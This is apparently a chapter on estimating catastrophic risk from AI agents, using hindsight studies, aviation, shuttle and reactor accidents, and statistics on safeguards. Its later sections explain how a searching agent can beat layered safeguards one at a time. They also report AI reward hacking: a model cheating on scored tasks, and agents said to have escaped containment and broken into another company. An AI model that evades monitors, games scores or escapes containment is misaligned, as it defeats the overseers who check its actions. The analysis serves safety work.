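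For systems that do have such broad access, Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) argue in *Dark Speculation* that the main obstacle is that analysts can't list all the harmful events frontier AI could cause, let alone assign them probabilities. This problem falls outside the economist Frank Knight's distinction between risk, where the probabilities are known, and uncertainty, where one can list the events but can't assign probabilities to them. Someone who tests a new drug may not know how often it damages the liver, but knows what liver damage looks like and which blood test detects it. Medicine took more than a century to develop the vocabulary and reporting systems that make such harms countable, and nobody has developed the equivalent for AI.

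Carpenter and colleagues divide all possible catastrophes into events that nobody has imagined, events that somebody has imagined but that have not yet happened, and events that people have already observed. They begin with a simple formula from insurance. The total loss up to time t is

X(t) = Z₁ + Z₂ + … + Z_N(t)

where N(t) is the number of catastrophes by then and each Z is the size of one loss. To use it, an insurer needs a rate for the catastrophes and a distribution for the losses, and can't specify either without some idea of what might happen.

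Suppose an insurer has seen one AI incident every ten years, with an average loss of $10 million, so its records imply an expected loss of $1 million a year. Then someone describes a plausible event that has never happened, and the insurer's specialists estimate that it has a one in 200 chance of happening each year and would cost $1 billion. This scenario adds $5 million a year to the expected loss, so the estimate from past losses covered only a sixth of the risk the insurer now recognises. Events nobody has imagined add an unknown further amount. Carpenter and colleagues use the term "Lucretius problem" for the habit of inferring future risks only from past experience.

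One proposal is for some teams to write detailed catastrophe scenarios and for separate teams of insurance specialists to estimate the probabilities and losses, repeating the process many times. Each round adds some events that nobody had imagined before. American insurers already do something like this for terrorism. In 2024, a federal programme asked them to estimate their losses from a fictional car bomb in Atlanta that spreads radioactive caesium, and specified the street corner, the amount of explosive and the wind speed.

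Under the model's assumptions, imagining possible events gives better estimates than relying on observed events alone, but real teams might not imagine the right events. They might also overestimate the probability of the events they do imagine. Slovic and colleagues warn that merely discussing an unlikely hazard can make it seem more probable, whatever the evidence. Leaders in recombinant DNA research soon regretted publicly raising the remote risk of contamination by new organisms. Having one team write the scenarios and another judge them, as Carpenter and colleagues suggest, should help somewhat. But neither team can tell how many events remain unimagined, so the company still wouldn't know when to stop looking for more.

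### How foreseeable the accidents were

After an accident, people often find that somebody had written a memo or that a test had given an odd reading. Experiments on hindsight give some reason to distrust the impression that the failure mode was therefore obvious beforehand and that better analysts would have listed it.

In *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (2003, a reprint of a 1975 paper), Fischhoff gave students short accounts of unfamiliar events, each with four possible outcomes. One account described the war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal that began in 1814. Some students read only the account. Others also read a final sentence saying how the war had ended, which was false for most of them. All the students then estimated how likely each outcome had been, given the account.

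Students who didn't know the ending gave a British victory a 34% chance on average, while those who had read that the British won gave it 57%. Believing that the Gurkhas had won raised the average estimate for a Gurkha victory from 21% to 38%. In all 24 such comparisons that Fischhoff made across the events, the reported outcome seemed more likely, by an average of 10.8 percentage points. Learning that something had happened roughly doubled its apparent odds, and the effect was greater for less likely outcomes.

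Telling people to ignore what they knew made little difference. The effect was still 9.2 points when Fischhoff asked other students to answer as if they hadn't known the ending, and 8.7 when he asked them to guess what students who didn't know it had answered. The ending also changed which facts seemed important. Students who had read of a British victory gave great weight to a remark that British officers had learned caution after sharp reverses, while those who had read of a Gurkha victory thought it fairly irrelevant. An investigator reading old test reports after a crash is in much the same position.

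These effects are large enough to matter but too small to make an unforeseeable accident seem obvious. The outcomes in the experiments also had initial chances of between 6% and 44%, so the results don't show how much hindsight distorts judgements of events that looked one-in-a-million beforehand. And hindsight can't account for documents written before the accidents, such as JPL's fault tree and the memo at Babcock & Wilcox.

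Such documents show that somebody foresaw the danger, but not how strongly it stood out at the time. Judging that requires also counting the equally worrying warnings that came to nothing. Suppose that 50 of the roughly 2,000 reports the Nuclear Regulatory Commission received in a year were as alarming as the one about Davis-Besse, and that one of those 50 foreshadowed a serious accident. A sensible reader would have given each of them a 2% chance of being that one. This would not have been enough to predict the accident at Three Mile Island, but it would have been ample reason to send every plant a letter telling operators not to turn down the emergency water.

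## Probabilities that rest on false assumptions

An analyst who has listed every failure mode can still get the risk badly wrong, because the calculation also depends on assumptions about how the system works. To get its figure of 0.0125%, for example, the company assumed that the safeguards fail independently and that the test cases resemble those in service. If either assumption is false, the true risk could be far from 0.0125%, and the analyst could not tell from the calculation.

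### Allowing for a flawed analysis

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, give a simple way to take this into account. They were writing about catastrophes such as a physics experiment destroying the Earth, but their reasoning applies to any very low estimate. When experts calculate the probability of a disaster, they are really giving its probability on the condition that their own argument is sound. Write X for the disaster, A for "the argument is sound" and ¬A for "the argument is flawed", and read the vertical bar as "given". Then

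P(X) = P(X|A) · P(A) + P(X|¬A) · P(¬A)

The experts' calculation gives only P(X|A), the probability of disaster if their argument is sound. Suppose that figure is one in a billion, the chance that the argument is seriously flawed is one in a thousand, and the chance of disaster if it is flawed is also one in a thousand. The probability that the argument is flawed and disaster happens is then one in a million. This brings the total to just over one in a million, about a thousand times the experts' figure. If the disaster did happen, by far the most likely explanation would be a mistake in the argument.

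For the company's agent, suppose there is a 5% chance that the analysis is flawed, and that harm gets through in 10% of dangerous cases if it is. The risk is

0.95 × 0.0125% + 0.05 × 10% ≈ 0.51%

or about 41 times the claimed figure. Nearly 98% of it comes from the possibility of a flaw, so making the safeguards more reliable would barely lower it.

Dependence between the safeguards could, by itself, raise the failure rate to 5% at most. A rate of 10% would require a wrong component probability, or a route around the safeguards like the program that runs at midnight. If the only flaw were the assumption of independence, the awkward 1% of cases described earlier would give a rate of 0.74% instead of 10%. The total would then be about 0.05%, still four times the claimed figure.

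The chance of a flaw and the failure rate given a flaw are both guesses, and the total risk depends heavily on them. If both are 1%, the total is only 0.022%. If the chance of a flaw is 5% and an analyst knows nothing about the failure rate in that case, they have to allow for harm getting through every time, which puts the total as high as 5.01%. Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011), in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*, argue for treating confidence in safety and reliability claims formally, because people can rarely be certain that such claims are true. It is more honest to say "We are 95% sure that the risk is at most 0.0125%" than "the risk is 0.0125%", but it is also a much weaker claim.

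### How arguments go wrong

Nobody keeps statistics on how often risk assessments contain serious errors, so Ord and colleagues look for rough substitutes, such as the rate at which journals retract papers. The raw rate for biomedical papers was about 6 in 100,000, but according to a statistical model it would be between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. Many flawed papers are never retracted, so even this range is closer to a minimum for the share of papers with serious errors.

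They divide an argument into its theory, its model and its calculations. The theory is the general background knowledge, such as the laws of gravity. The model applies the theory to the case at hand, for instance by deciding which planets matter to an asteroid's path. The calculations then produce a number from the model. If mistakes in arithmetic have nothing to do with whether the theory and model are adequate, then

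P(A) = P(theory adequate) · P(model adequate given the theory) · P(calculations correct)

Someone who is 98% sure of the theory, 98% sure of the model given the theory, and 99% sure of the calculations should be about 95% sure that all three are right. These small doubts together produce the 5% doubt in the agent example.

Lord Kelvin's estimate of the Earth's age was wrong because of a flaw in his theory. He calculated from the planet's heat that it was between 20 and 40 million years old, before anyone knew that radioactive decay produces heat. The designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test had an adequate theory but the wrong model. They left out the contribution of lithium-7, so the bomb exploded with a force of 15 megatons instead of the 4 to 8 they had predicted, and its fallout killed a Japanese fisherman.

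Calculations go wrong more often than one might hope. Ord and colleagues estimate from studies of hospitals that staff get the dose wrong for 1–2% of the drugs they give, even though lives depend on it. Calculations on fault trees can also go wrong because a large tree has far too many minimal cut sets for a computer to keep, so the software drops those below some probability threshold. Epstein and Rauzy point out in *Can We Trust PSA?* (PSA is probabilistic safety assessment) that this can make the risk estimate too low. For example, if the software keeps a thousand cut sets with a probability of one in a billion each, and drops a million that are each a hundred times less likely, it understates the risk by a factor of more than ten.

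Analysts usually can't detect errors caused by approximation, because all the standard tools make similar approximations. Epstein and Rauzy calculated all 181 accident sequences of one large nuclear model exactly and found that the standard method was wrong for a significant proportion of them, though they warn against drawing firm conclusions from one model. The agent's tree has eight cut sets and is small enough to check by hand, so its weak points are the theory, which assumes that an agent's behaviour in tests is a good guide to its behaviour in service, and the model, which assumes that the safeguards are independent and can't be bypassed.

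### Can doubt about the analysis make the risk lower?

When the estimated risk is very small, a flaw in the analysis is more likely to mean that the experts underestimated the risk than that they overestimated it. Ord and colleagues accept that doubts about an analysis might move an ordinary probability, such as a 50% chance of failure, either way. But if the analysis gives one in a billion, almost any other value is higher. The same applies to the agent. If the company's analysis is flawed, the true risk could be at most 0.0125 percentage points below the estimate, since it can't fall below zero, but it could be several percentage points above it.

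This reply is convincing when the claimed risk is tiny, but gets weaker as the claimed risk grows. It also matters whether the analysts chose a pessimistic value at every step, because many of their errors would then have made the risk look too high. Ord and colleagues don't think pessimistic values are enough by themselves, because a margin on each number doesn't protect against using the wrong theory.

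New arguments can never remove the doubt entirely, since they might also be flawed, but they can reduce it. Suppose a second team analyses the agent in an entirely different way, reaches the same 0.0125%, and also has a 5% chance of being wrong. If the two teams' errors are independent, the chance that both are wrong is 0.25%, and the total risk falls from 0.51% to about 0.04%.

This assumption failed for the student programmers. If a tenth of each team's chance of error comes from mistakes that both would make, the total is about 0.08%, roughly double. That would still be a great improvement on a single analysis. The reply therefore stands, but only for teams that think differently, and these can be hard to find. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (Johnson, 2017) describes how CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, assessed the fear that its Large Hadron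 Collider might create a black hole and destroy the Earth. All five members of its safety group came from CERN's own theory division, and about half of the world's particle physicists used the laboratory.

The arguments for the collider's safety also changed several times. In 1999 physicists said that no collider in the foreseeable future could make a black hole. In 2001 two teams showed that, under certain assumptions, this one could. CERN reported in 2003 that such black holes would evaporate at once, but the next year a pioneer of the theory of black hole evaporation cast doubt on that claim. CERN commissioned new work, published in 2008, that relied partly on observations of white dwarf stars.

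Each new argument supported the same conclusion, that the collider was safe, and it has since run for years without harming the planet. The history is therefore good evidence that careful experts produce flawed arguments, but it doesn't show that their conclusions were false. P(¬A) can be large while P(X|¬A) is very small. Using the formula requires considering both, and it is usually harder to find a basis for estimating the second.

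Ord and colleagues also apply the method to their own argument. Suppose there is a 90% chance that they are wrong and people should accept the experts' estimate of one in a billion, and a 10% chance that the right estimate is one in a million. The combined estimate is then about one in ten million, a hundred times the experts' figure.

### Aloha Airlines Flight 243

People can have good reasons to hold a technological belief that turns out to be false. The sociologist John Downer calls an accident caused by such a belief an "epistemic accident". Downer (2010) develops the idea in *Anatomy of a Disaster* through an Aloha Airlines flight in Hawaii on 28 April 1988. The Boeing 737 had just levelled off at 24,000 feet when about 18 feet of the cabin roof tore away. The rush of air swept a flight attendant to her death, but the pilots landed the plane on Maui with the passengers still strapped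 into their seats.

Boeing's engineers had planned for a torn fuselage. They had divided the skin into panels ten inches square, edged with metal strips called tear straps. If the skin ruptured, the straps would redirect the crack so that a single panel flapped open and let the air out gently. For extra safety, they allowed for a 40-inch crack, because they thought the worst damage would come from a broken engine blade and expected a blade to tear that far.

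They also tested these beliefs. They drove two 15-inch blades through a pressurised section of fuselage, and the skin flapped as predicted. To check for metal fatigue, they pressurised and depressurised half a fuselage section 150,000 times, twice the number of flights they had designed it for, and found no major cracks. The Aloha aircraft had made 89,680 flights.

But on early 737s, the glue that joined the overlapping sheets of the skin was hard to apply properly. Where it did not stick, salt water got in and corroded the metal, and the load that the glue should have carried passed to the rivets. Tiny cracks formed around many neighbouring rivet holes. Engineers knew about such cracks, but believed that none could grow from invisible to 40 inches between two inspections. None had to grow that far, because a whole row of them joined up almost at once into a crack that the tear straps could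 not stop.

Downer contrasts epistemic accidents with the system accidents that Perrow described. A system accident is a freak combination of ordinary faults, so it will probably never happen again in the same form, and engineers learn little from it. An epistemic accident will probably recur until somebody corrects the false belief behind it, but engineers learn something new from it. In 1954, two de Havilland Comet airliners broke up within four months of each other. The wreckage of the first lay in the sea, and investigators had not yet worked out why it had failed when the second broke up. Downer also expects more epistemic accidents with new technologies, because people have had less time to find out which of their beliefs about them are false. If he is right, AI developers should expect many such accidents.

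### Would better tests have found the error?

Downer thinks that nobody could have foreseen the accident and that no practical test programme would have prevented it. Boeing's fatigue test used a new, properly bonded section in a dry laboratory. The Aloha aircraft was 19 years old, badly bonded, and had always flown in warm, salty air. To reproduce every combination of age, climate and manufacturing fault, Boeing would have had to test hundreds of aircraft for decades. Engineers have to leave most such differences out of a test, and they choose which ones based on the same beliefs that the test is supposed to check.

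From the record, the accident looks more foreseeable than that. According to *Boeing 737-200*, a case history by the American aviation regulator, the FAA, airlines had reported corrosion in these joints since 1970, and Boeing stopped using the design in 1972. Reports of tear straps coming unstuck began in 1974. By 1987 inspectors had found fatigue cracks at several joints, and Boeing recommended inspecting all of them. The FAA required inspection of only one pair of joints, and the roof tore at a different one. After the accident, a passenger reported noticing a crack in the fuselage as she boarded.

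The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigated the accident, voted four to one to put the main blame on the airline's maintenance, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Probers Blame Aloha Airline in Fatal Accident*. It also found that laxity at the regulator and at Boeing had contributed.

People had foreseen cracks in the joints, but not that a crack would take the roof off. This mistake also weakened another safeguard. When engineers drew up a programme of special inspections for ageing 737s, they left out the thin skin of the fuselage because they expected any rupture there to flap open harmlessly and be noticed. A fault tree would have shown the inspections and the tear straps as two separate layers of defence, even though the inspections were weaker because engineers trusted the tear straps.

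Once airlines had begun to report the bad bonding, Boeing could have run a fatigue test on a fuselage section with failed glue and corroded rivets. That test might well have revealed the error by showing the cracks joining up, and it would not have required hundreds of aircraft. More testing of the kind Boeing had already done would have been useless. The investigators recommended that all future airliners undergo fatigue tests to at least twice their expected working life, much like the test the 737's fuselage section had already passed. More usefully, they also asked manufacturers to identify the structures where many small cracks could form together.

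Downer's general point still holds despite this criticism. Engineers can always find one more difference between a test and real conditions, and until something goes wrong they can't be sure which difference matters. But his account makes the accident seem more like bad luck than it was, since the first reports of corrosion came eighteen years before the loss of the roof.

### What a clean test record can establish

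Suppose that the company had no false beliefs about its test cases at all, and that they matched the cases in service perfectly. It still could not establish a very low failure rate by testing. If the true failure probability is p, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. The largest p that would still give a clean record at least 5% of the time satisfies

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

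because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three. After 1,000 dangerous cases without harm, the company can be 95% confident only that the failure rate is below about 0.3%, which is 24 times its claimed 0.0125%. To support a claim of one in a million, it would need three million cases.

In aviation, the usual requirement for the most critical systems is far stricter. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), consider a system that may fail only once in a billion flights of ten hours. Its average time to failure would be about ten billion hours. On average, testing a single copy would take more than a million years to produce one failure, and testing 10,000 copies at once would take 114 years.

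Butler and Finelli used data from an earlier experiment to examine whether developers could do better by correcting each fault as they find it and extrapolating from the improvement. In one program, removing the first six faults had reduced the failure rate per input from 98% to less than 0.1%. If progress continued at the same pace, the developers would need to remove 23 faults to meet the aviation requirement, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years.

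Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, explain that each repair improves reliability less than the last because the faults that cause frequent failures appear early, leaving rarer ones. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in about 5,000 years of running.

They also approach the problem by asking what a reasonable person should believe after a period without failures. For somebody who starts with no opinion about the failure rate, the probability that a system which has run for t₀ hours without failing will run for a further t hours is

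t₀ / (t₀ + t)

After a system has run for 1,000 hours without failure, there is an even chance that it will last another 1,000, and only about one chance in a thousand that it will last another million. If a tester can run the system for only 1,000 hours, he can't conclude that it will probably last a million unless he more or less believed that before he started.

That belief could come from other evidence, such as a developer's good record. But if a development method has succeeded ten times out of ten, and we had no opinion about it beforehand, the same kind of reasoning gives a probability of 11/12 that it will succeed again. The chance of failure is then about 8%, far above a target of one in a billion. The calculation also assumes that the new project is similar to the old ones, and nobody knows how to measure the similarity of two pieces of software.

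These arguments set no fixed limit on how much reliability testing can demonstrate. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, complain that readers had credited them with one, often a failure probability of 1 in 10,000 or 1 in 100,000 per use, when they had meant that the limit depends on the system and on how much testing somebody can pay for. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, argues that developers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in all. It is easiest when a system receives inputs rarely and testers can run them quickly. By Butler and Finelli's own figures, a requirement that takes over a million years to test when a system receives ten inputs a second would take 16 days if the system received one input a month and testers could run each one in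 a tenth of a second.

A safeguard that only has to act in rare dangerous cases is in this favourable position, and a company could run its monitor on millions of artificial cases overnight. Littlewood and Strigini noted in 2011 that faster computers had made much longer tests possible, and that other doubts had become more important as a result. These include whether the simulated environment is realistic and whether the answers are marked correctly. If an AI model with the same blind spots as the monitor marked the answers, it would mark the monitor's misses as harmless, and the test record would not show them as failures.

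### The Space Shuttle's odds

For most systems with very low claimed risks, nobody ever finds out whether the claim was right. The Space Shuttle was an exception because it flew and failed often enough for people to check.

The physicist Richard Feynman served on the commission that investigated the loss of the shuttle *Challenger* in January 1986. In an appendix to its report, he wrote that estimates of the chance of losing a shuttle and its crew ranged from about 1 in 100 to 1 in 100,000 per flight. The higher figures came from working engineers and the lower ones from managers. Feynman pointed out that at 1 in 100,000, NASA could have launched a shuttle every day for 300 years and expected to lose only one.

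The managers could have consulted the record of earlier solid-fuel rockets, the type used for the shuttle's two boosters. A safety official at the launch range had studied nearly 2,900 flights of these rockets and found that 121 had failed, or about 1 in 24. Feynman thought 1 in 50 was more reasonable for mature rockets, and that great care might bring the rate below 1 in 100. NASA officials replied that those rockets had carried no people, and they treated the requirement that a crewed vehicle's probability of success be very close to one as an estimate of that probability.

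NASA lost two shuttles in 135 flights, or about 1 in 68: *Challenger* on the 25th flight and *Columbia* on the 113th, in February 2003. If the true risk had been 1 in 100,000 per flight, the chance of two or more losses would have been about one in a million. At 1 in 100, it would have been 39%. Two losses are too few to estimate the rate precisely, and anything from about 1 in 500 to 1 in 20 fits them reasonably well. But they are enough to rule out the managers' figure of 1 in 100,000.

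Towards the end of the programme, NASA's analysts recalculated the risk of earlier flights using what they had learned since. They put it at about 1 in 10 for the first flights and about 1 in 90 for the last ones. So even the engineers had probably been too optimistic at the time. The new figures may also be wrong. If the risk had been 1 in 10 on each flight, NASA would have had only an 8% chance of completing the 24 successful flights before *Challenger*. NASA may have been lucky, or the analysts, who knew how two shuttles had been lost, may have overestimated those dangers in the early years.

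The engineers' estimate was roughly right as a rate, but no one could use it to predict what would destroy the next shuttle. A leaking booster joint destroyed *Challenger*. *Columbia* broke up during re-entry because a piece of insulating foam had broken off its fuel tank during launch 16 days earlier and made a hole in the wing. Foam had come off on many earlier flights, and managers had come to regard it as a maintenance problem.

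### Reactor estimates and Fukushima

The record of nuclear power is harder to interpret. Later assessments of individual plants mostly put the yearly chance of a core melt between one in 10,000 and one in 100,000, a range that includes the *Reactor Safety Study*'s one in 20,000. By March 2011 the world's commercial reactors had run for about 14,500 reactor-years. At one in 20,000, the expected number of core melts was 0.7. There had been one at Three Mile Island, one at Chernobyl, and then three within a few days at Fukushima Daiichi in Japan.

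The engineers who designed Fukushima Daiichi in the 1960s assumed that no tsunami there would be higher than about 3 metres, based on one that had crossed the Pacific from Chile in 1960. The owner, the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), raised the figure to 5.7 metres in 2002. On 11 March 2011 an earthquake cut off the plant's outside power, and its emergency generators started as intended. Less than an hour later, a tsunami some 14 metres high swept over the site, which stood 10 metres above the sea. It flooded generators and electrical switchgear, many of them in basements, so reactors 1 to 3 lost the power they needed for cooling.

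An analyst could have accurately estimated how often a diesel generator fails to start, and correctly multiplied that probability by the same figure for its backup. But both estimates applied only to dry generators, so they were irrelevant once the site flooded.

This was less excusable than the error about the 737's skin, because in 2008 TEPCO's own engineers had calculated that an earthquake in a certain position could send up to 15.7 metres of water over the site. Their managers considered the scenario too speculative to act on and asked a professional society to study the method. The reactors at the Onagawa plant, which was further north and closer to the earthquake, shut down safely. That plant stood on ground almost 15 metres high because its designers had taken old tsunamis more seriously.

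People disagree about how to count these accidents. Counting each of the five melted cores separately gives one per 2,900 reactor-years. But a single tsunami caused the three meltdowns at Fukushima, so they could reasonably count as one accident, which brings the total to three, or one per 4,800 reactor-years. Wider counts include partial melts at early power reactors such as Fermi 1, for a total of about a dozen, or one per 1,200. Others would leave out Chernobyl, because no Western regulator would have licensed a reactor of that design.

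The conclusion depends on whether we count core melts or accidents. If the true rate were one in 20,000, the chance of five or more independent core melts would be about one in 1,000, so five melts would seem to refute the estimate. The chance of three or more accidents would be about 4%, and of two or more about one in six, which is hardly surprising. Five reactors have melted, but the three melts at Fukushima were not independent, so it makes more sense to count accidents when testing the estimate this way. The record then suggests that the calculated rates were too low but doesn't prove it.

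Defenders of probabilistic risk assessment add that each figure applies to a particular plant, whereas the world record combines good plants with bad ones and 1960s equipment with later improvements. Japanese operators had mostly calculated the risk of accidents that start inside the plant. Nobody had done a full tsunami assessment for Fukushima, so the accident there doesn't show that the method failed. A full assessment would have identified the generators in the basements as a weakness. The defenders also value these studies more for finding a plant's weakest parts than for the final number. The *Reactor Safety Study* supports them, because it drew attention to small leaks and human error before the Three Mile Island accident.

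This argument defends the method better than it defends the number. After almost any serious accident, somebody can point to a false assumption and conclude that the calculation didn't apply to that plant. Removing all such accidents leaves P(X|A), the risk given that the assumptions hold, but people who live near a reactor are exposed to P(X), the total risk. If the true rate were one accident in 4,800 reactor-years and the calculated rate were one in 20,000, the calculation would miss about three quarters of the risk. That fraction is very rough because it is based on only three accidents.

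Airliners meet extremely strict requirements even though the calculations behind those requirements can't work in principle. Downer argues that aviation engineers depend less on the calculations than it appears. They change their designs slowly, have thousands of similar aircraft in service, and have learned from decades of crashes which of their beliefs were false. He thinks this approach is specific to aviation and doesn't carry over easily to nuclear power. It is even harder to apply for a company that gives its agent a new model every few months.

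## Systems and people that adapt to the safeguards

The calculations so far have mostly treated dangerous cases as arriving by chance. Putting a plant's generators in the basement, for example, doesn't make a tsunami more likely to hit it. But some failures happen because something keeps trying until it gets past a safeguard, and people also change how they work once a safeguard protects them. A component probability can then be correct when somebody measures it and wrong soon afterwards, partly because the safeguard is there.

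### Random failures and failures that something searches for

Suppose the company adds a filter to block dangerous inputs before they reach the agent, and tests show that it misses 1 in 10,000 of those drawn at random. If one dangerous input arrives by accident each day, the first miss will take about 27 years on average. Now suppose a program generates dangerous inputs and keeps submitting them until one gets through. The chance that at least one of n independent attempts succeeds is

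P(at least one miss) = 1 − (1 − 1/10,000)ⁿ

which is about 63% for 10,000 attempts and more than 99% for 50,000. At ten attempts a second, 50,000 attempts take less than an hour and a half.

The tests gave the right figure for a random input. If a person or system is searching for an input that gets past the safeguards, the company also needs to know how many attempts the searcher can make and how much the searcher learns from each failed attempt.

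Real attempts are rarely independent. Small variations on an input that the filter has blocked will mostly fail too, which slows the search. But a searcher who learns from failed attempts can be much faster than chance, especially against several safeguards. If three safeguards each independently miss 5% of cases, random attempts would take 8,000 tries on average to pass all three at once. If the searcher can tell which safeguard blocked an attempt, and can change the part it reacted to without changing the rest, the safeguards can be beaten one at a time, like a combination lock whose dials each click at the right position. That takes about 20 tries per safeguard, or 60 in all.

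The company's one advantage is that failed attempts leave traces. Suppose the agent rewrites every blocked action and tries again, with a 5% chance of getting past the monitor each time. The chance that at least one of 60 versions gets through is 95%. If the company counts blocked actions and stops the agent after the third, the chance is only 14%.

### Why optimisation finds what designers overlooked

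Any process that compares many options and picks the one with the best score can select a harmful option that a safeguard misses, even without hostile intent. Suppose there are 10,000 ways to complete a task, and ten of them would do harm that the monitor misses. An agent that picks one at random does this harm once in 1,000 tasks on average. But if those ten are also the fastest, perhaps because they skip a slow check, an agent that always picks the fastest does harm every time.

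Goodhart's law describes a similar effect. In 1975 Charles Goodhart, an economist at the Bank of England, remarked that statistical regularities tend to break down once a government relies on them for control. People now use the law more broadly to mean that a measure becomes less reliable when it becomes a target. For example, the number of library books pupils borrow is a fair guide to how much they read. If the school starts giving prizes for borrowing, some pupils will borrow piles of books they never open.

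This could happen if the company used the monitor's ratings to train the agent. Training would favour actions the monitor rates as harmless, including harmful ones it misjudges. The monitor's 5% miss rate was measured on an agent trained without the monitor, so that rate would no longer apply.

Yudkowsky, in *Unforeseen maximum*, describes how designers fail to foresee such problems. A designer chooses a goal because the most effective way to achieve it seems to be something good, but hasn't thought of another way that is even more effective. Someone might tell an AI system to produce smiles, expecting it to make people happy, when it could produce far more smiles by turning all the matter within reach into microscopic smiley faces.

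A version of the article on Arbital, a reference site, gives a tamer example. The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber suggested giving an AI system the goal of getting better at compressing the data from its senses. He expected it to do art and science, since both reveal patterns. But the system could score much higher by having a device encrypt long streams of ones or zeros and then reveal the key, because data that had looked random would then compress to almost nothing.

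Suppose a designer specifies a score U but actually values V. Among the options the designer considered, art and science did best on U and well on V. The machine has more options, including one that is higher on U but much lower on V. This could be described as one more failure mode missing from the analyst's list, but it is more likely to occur than a random fault would be, because an optimiser selects the option with the highest score, whereas a random fault would hit a missing option only by chance.

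Arbital's *Nearest unblocked strategy* explains that forbidding a bad option may achieve little, because the system's next-best option may be the most similar one that the ban doesn't cover. For example, a cleaning robot that earns a point for every gram of dust it collects might tip out its bag and collect the same dust again. If its owner forbids it to empty the bag on the floor, it might do the same thing on the sofa.

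A commenter on *Nearest unblocked strategy versus learning patches* objects that people who write such patches usually know the system well enough to write fairly general ones. The robot's owner could subtract a point for every gram of dust released anywhere, which would solve the problem. The objection holds when the owner understands what the robot is doing and can define it exactly. It is much harder to write a rule that covers every action resembling a data leak without also stopping the agent from doing its job.

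Blocking one route can therefore change the probabilities of the others. Eliminating a random fault that causes 80% of all harm removes 80% of the harm. But if the agent is looking for the fastest way to finish its work, blocking the fastest harmful route may prevent almost no harm, because the agent will take the second fastest. The fault tree would still show the old, low probability for that second route.

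### Do AI systems search for gaps?

All this assumes a system that seeks out the gaps in its safeguards, and a critic could reasonably deny that most AI systems do so. A language model that misreads a spreadsheet column isn't looking for a gap. Its mistake is more like a relief valve sticking at random, and for mistakes of that kind the figure that assumes random failures is the right one to use.

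A search process can find ways around safeguards without any intent, as bacteria do when they evolve resistance to antibiotics. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks repeatedly, and training reinforces the behavior that scored well. If one attempt in 10,000 scores well by exploiting a flaw in the scoring, a million attempts will include about 100 that do, and training will reinforce the exploit each time.

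Reward hacking means scoring well by means the designers did not intend. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, reported in June 2025 that OpenAI's o3 model had tried to cheat in about 30% of its runs on one set of research tasks, but in less than 1% on another set. METR thought the difference arose because o3 could see the scoring in the first set. An average rate across both sets would have understated cheating on the first and overstated it on the second.

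This behaviour has also occurred outside harmless puzzles. Booth (2026), in *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model*, reports that OpenAI agents escaped containment in July 2026 and broke into another company, Hugging Face, while trying to cheat on a security test. An OpenAI employee told Booth that the company always tries to patch the flaws behind such escapes, but can't patch against everything a creative AI system might do.

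This evidence only partly answers the critic. It shows that some current models look for unintended ways to get a good score, far more in some situations than in others, but not that they set out to do harm or to defeat safeguards for its own sake. That gives the company little reassurance, because even an agent with no harmful motive has a reason to get around a monitor that could stop it from finishing a task.

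### How NASA got used to damaged seals

People also adapt to safeguards, usually without noticing. The best-known study of this is *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996) by the sociologist Diane Vaughan, about the leaking booster joint that destroyed the space shuttle *Challenger* in January 1986.

Each joint in the boosters had two rubber seals called O-rings, a primary and a backup. The design was meant to keep hot gas from the burning fuel away from both. After the second shuttle flight, in November 1981, engineers found that gas had eroded a primary ring. They worked out how much erosion a ring could survive and concluded that the damage was well within the limit. From then on they expected some erosion. In January 1985, after the coldest launch so far, they found that gas had blown past the primary rings in two joints. On a flight that spring, a primary ring burned through and the gas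 began to erode the backup. Each time, engineers and managers judged the risk acceptable, partly because there was a backup.

NASA officials once claimed a safety factor of three for the space shuttle's O-rings, because a ring had eroded only a third as deep as it would have to before it failed. Feynman, who served on the commission that investigated the Challenger accident, thought this made no sense. If a beam cracks a third of the way through in a bridge designed to carry its load without damage, the bridge has no safety factor, because the engineers no longer understand what it is doing.

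The evening before *Challenger*'s last launch, the forecast was for temperatures below freezing, and engineers at the contractor, Morton Thiokol, recommended waiting for warmer weather. NASA managers challenged their evidence, and Thiokol's managers overruled them. The discussion focused on the seven earlier flights with damaged rings. One of them had launched in warm weather, so temperature didn't seem to matter much. The commission later also looked at the flights without damage. All four of the coldest flights had damaged rings, compared with three of the other twenty. If temperature had made no difference, the chance of all four being among the seven damaged flights would have been about 1 in 300.

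Vaughan concluded that the managers had mostly followed the rules, although she had expected to find that they broke them to keep to their schedule. She called this pattern the "normalisation of deviance". People first treat a sign of trouble as a departure from what they expect. They study it, accept it and carry on, and when nothing terrible happens, it becomes the standard against which they judge the next, slightly worse sign. Perrow thought she had given too much weight to culture and too little to power, given that managers overruled the people who objected. His criticism applies better to the evening before the launch than to the previous four years, when many of the same engineers had approved the joint.

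Barkett and colleagues have applied Vaughan's idea to AI companies, and it could affect the agent's monitor. Most of the monitor's alarms will be false, because most of the agent's actions are harmless. Suppose the staff make the monitor slightly less sensitive each month to keep alarms down, and each change raises its miss rate by a tenth. Nobody would worry much about the first change, from 5% to 5.5%, but after twelve changes the miss rate is nearly 16%, and the safety analysis may still use 5%.

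### Drift towards the limits

Jens Rasmussen, a Danish safety researcher, explained in 1997 why changes like these tend to bring an organisation closer to an accident. He pictured its people as working within three limits: the point where the organisation loses too much money to survive, the point where staff can't cope with the workload, and the point where an accident happens. Managers push for lower costs and staff look for easier ways to do the job, and both pressures tend to move the work towards the third limit. People notice every day how close they are to the limits of money and effort, but may get no sign that they are close to an accident.

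Defence in depth can make the limit even harder to see. If one safeguard stops working while the others hold, nothing visible happens. The people who let it lapse have saved time and done no apparent damage, so they have good reason to do it again. Meanwhile, another group may be neglecting a different safeguard because they are relying on the first.

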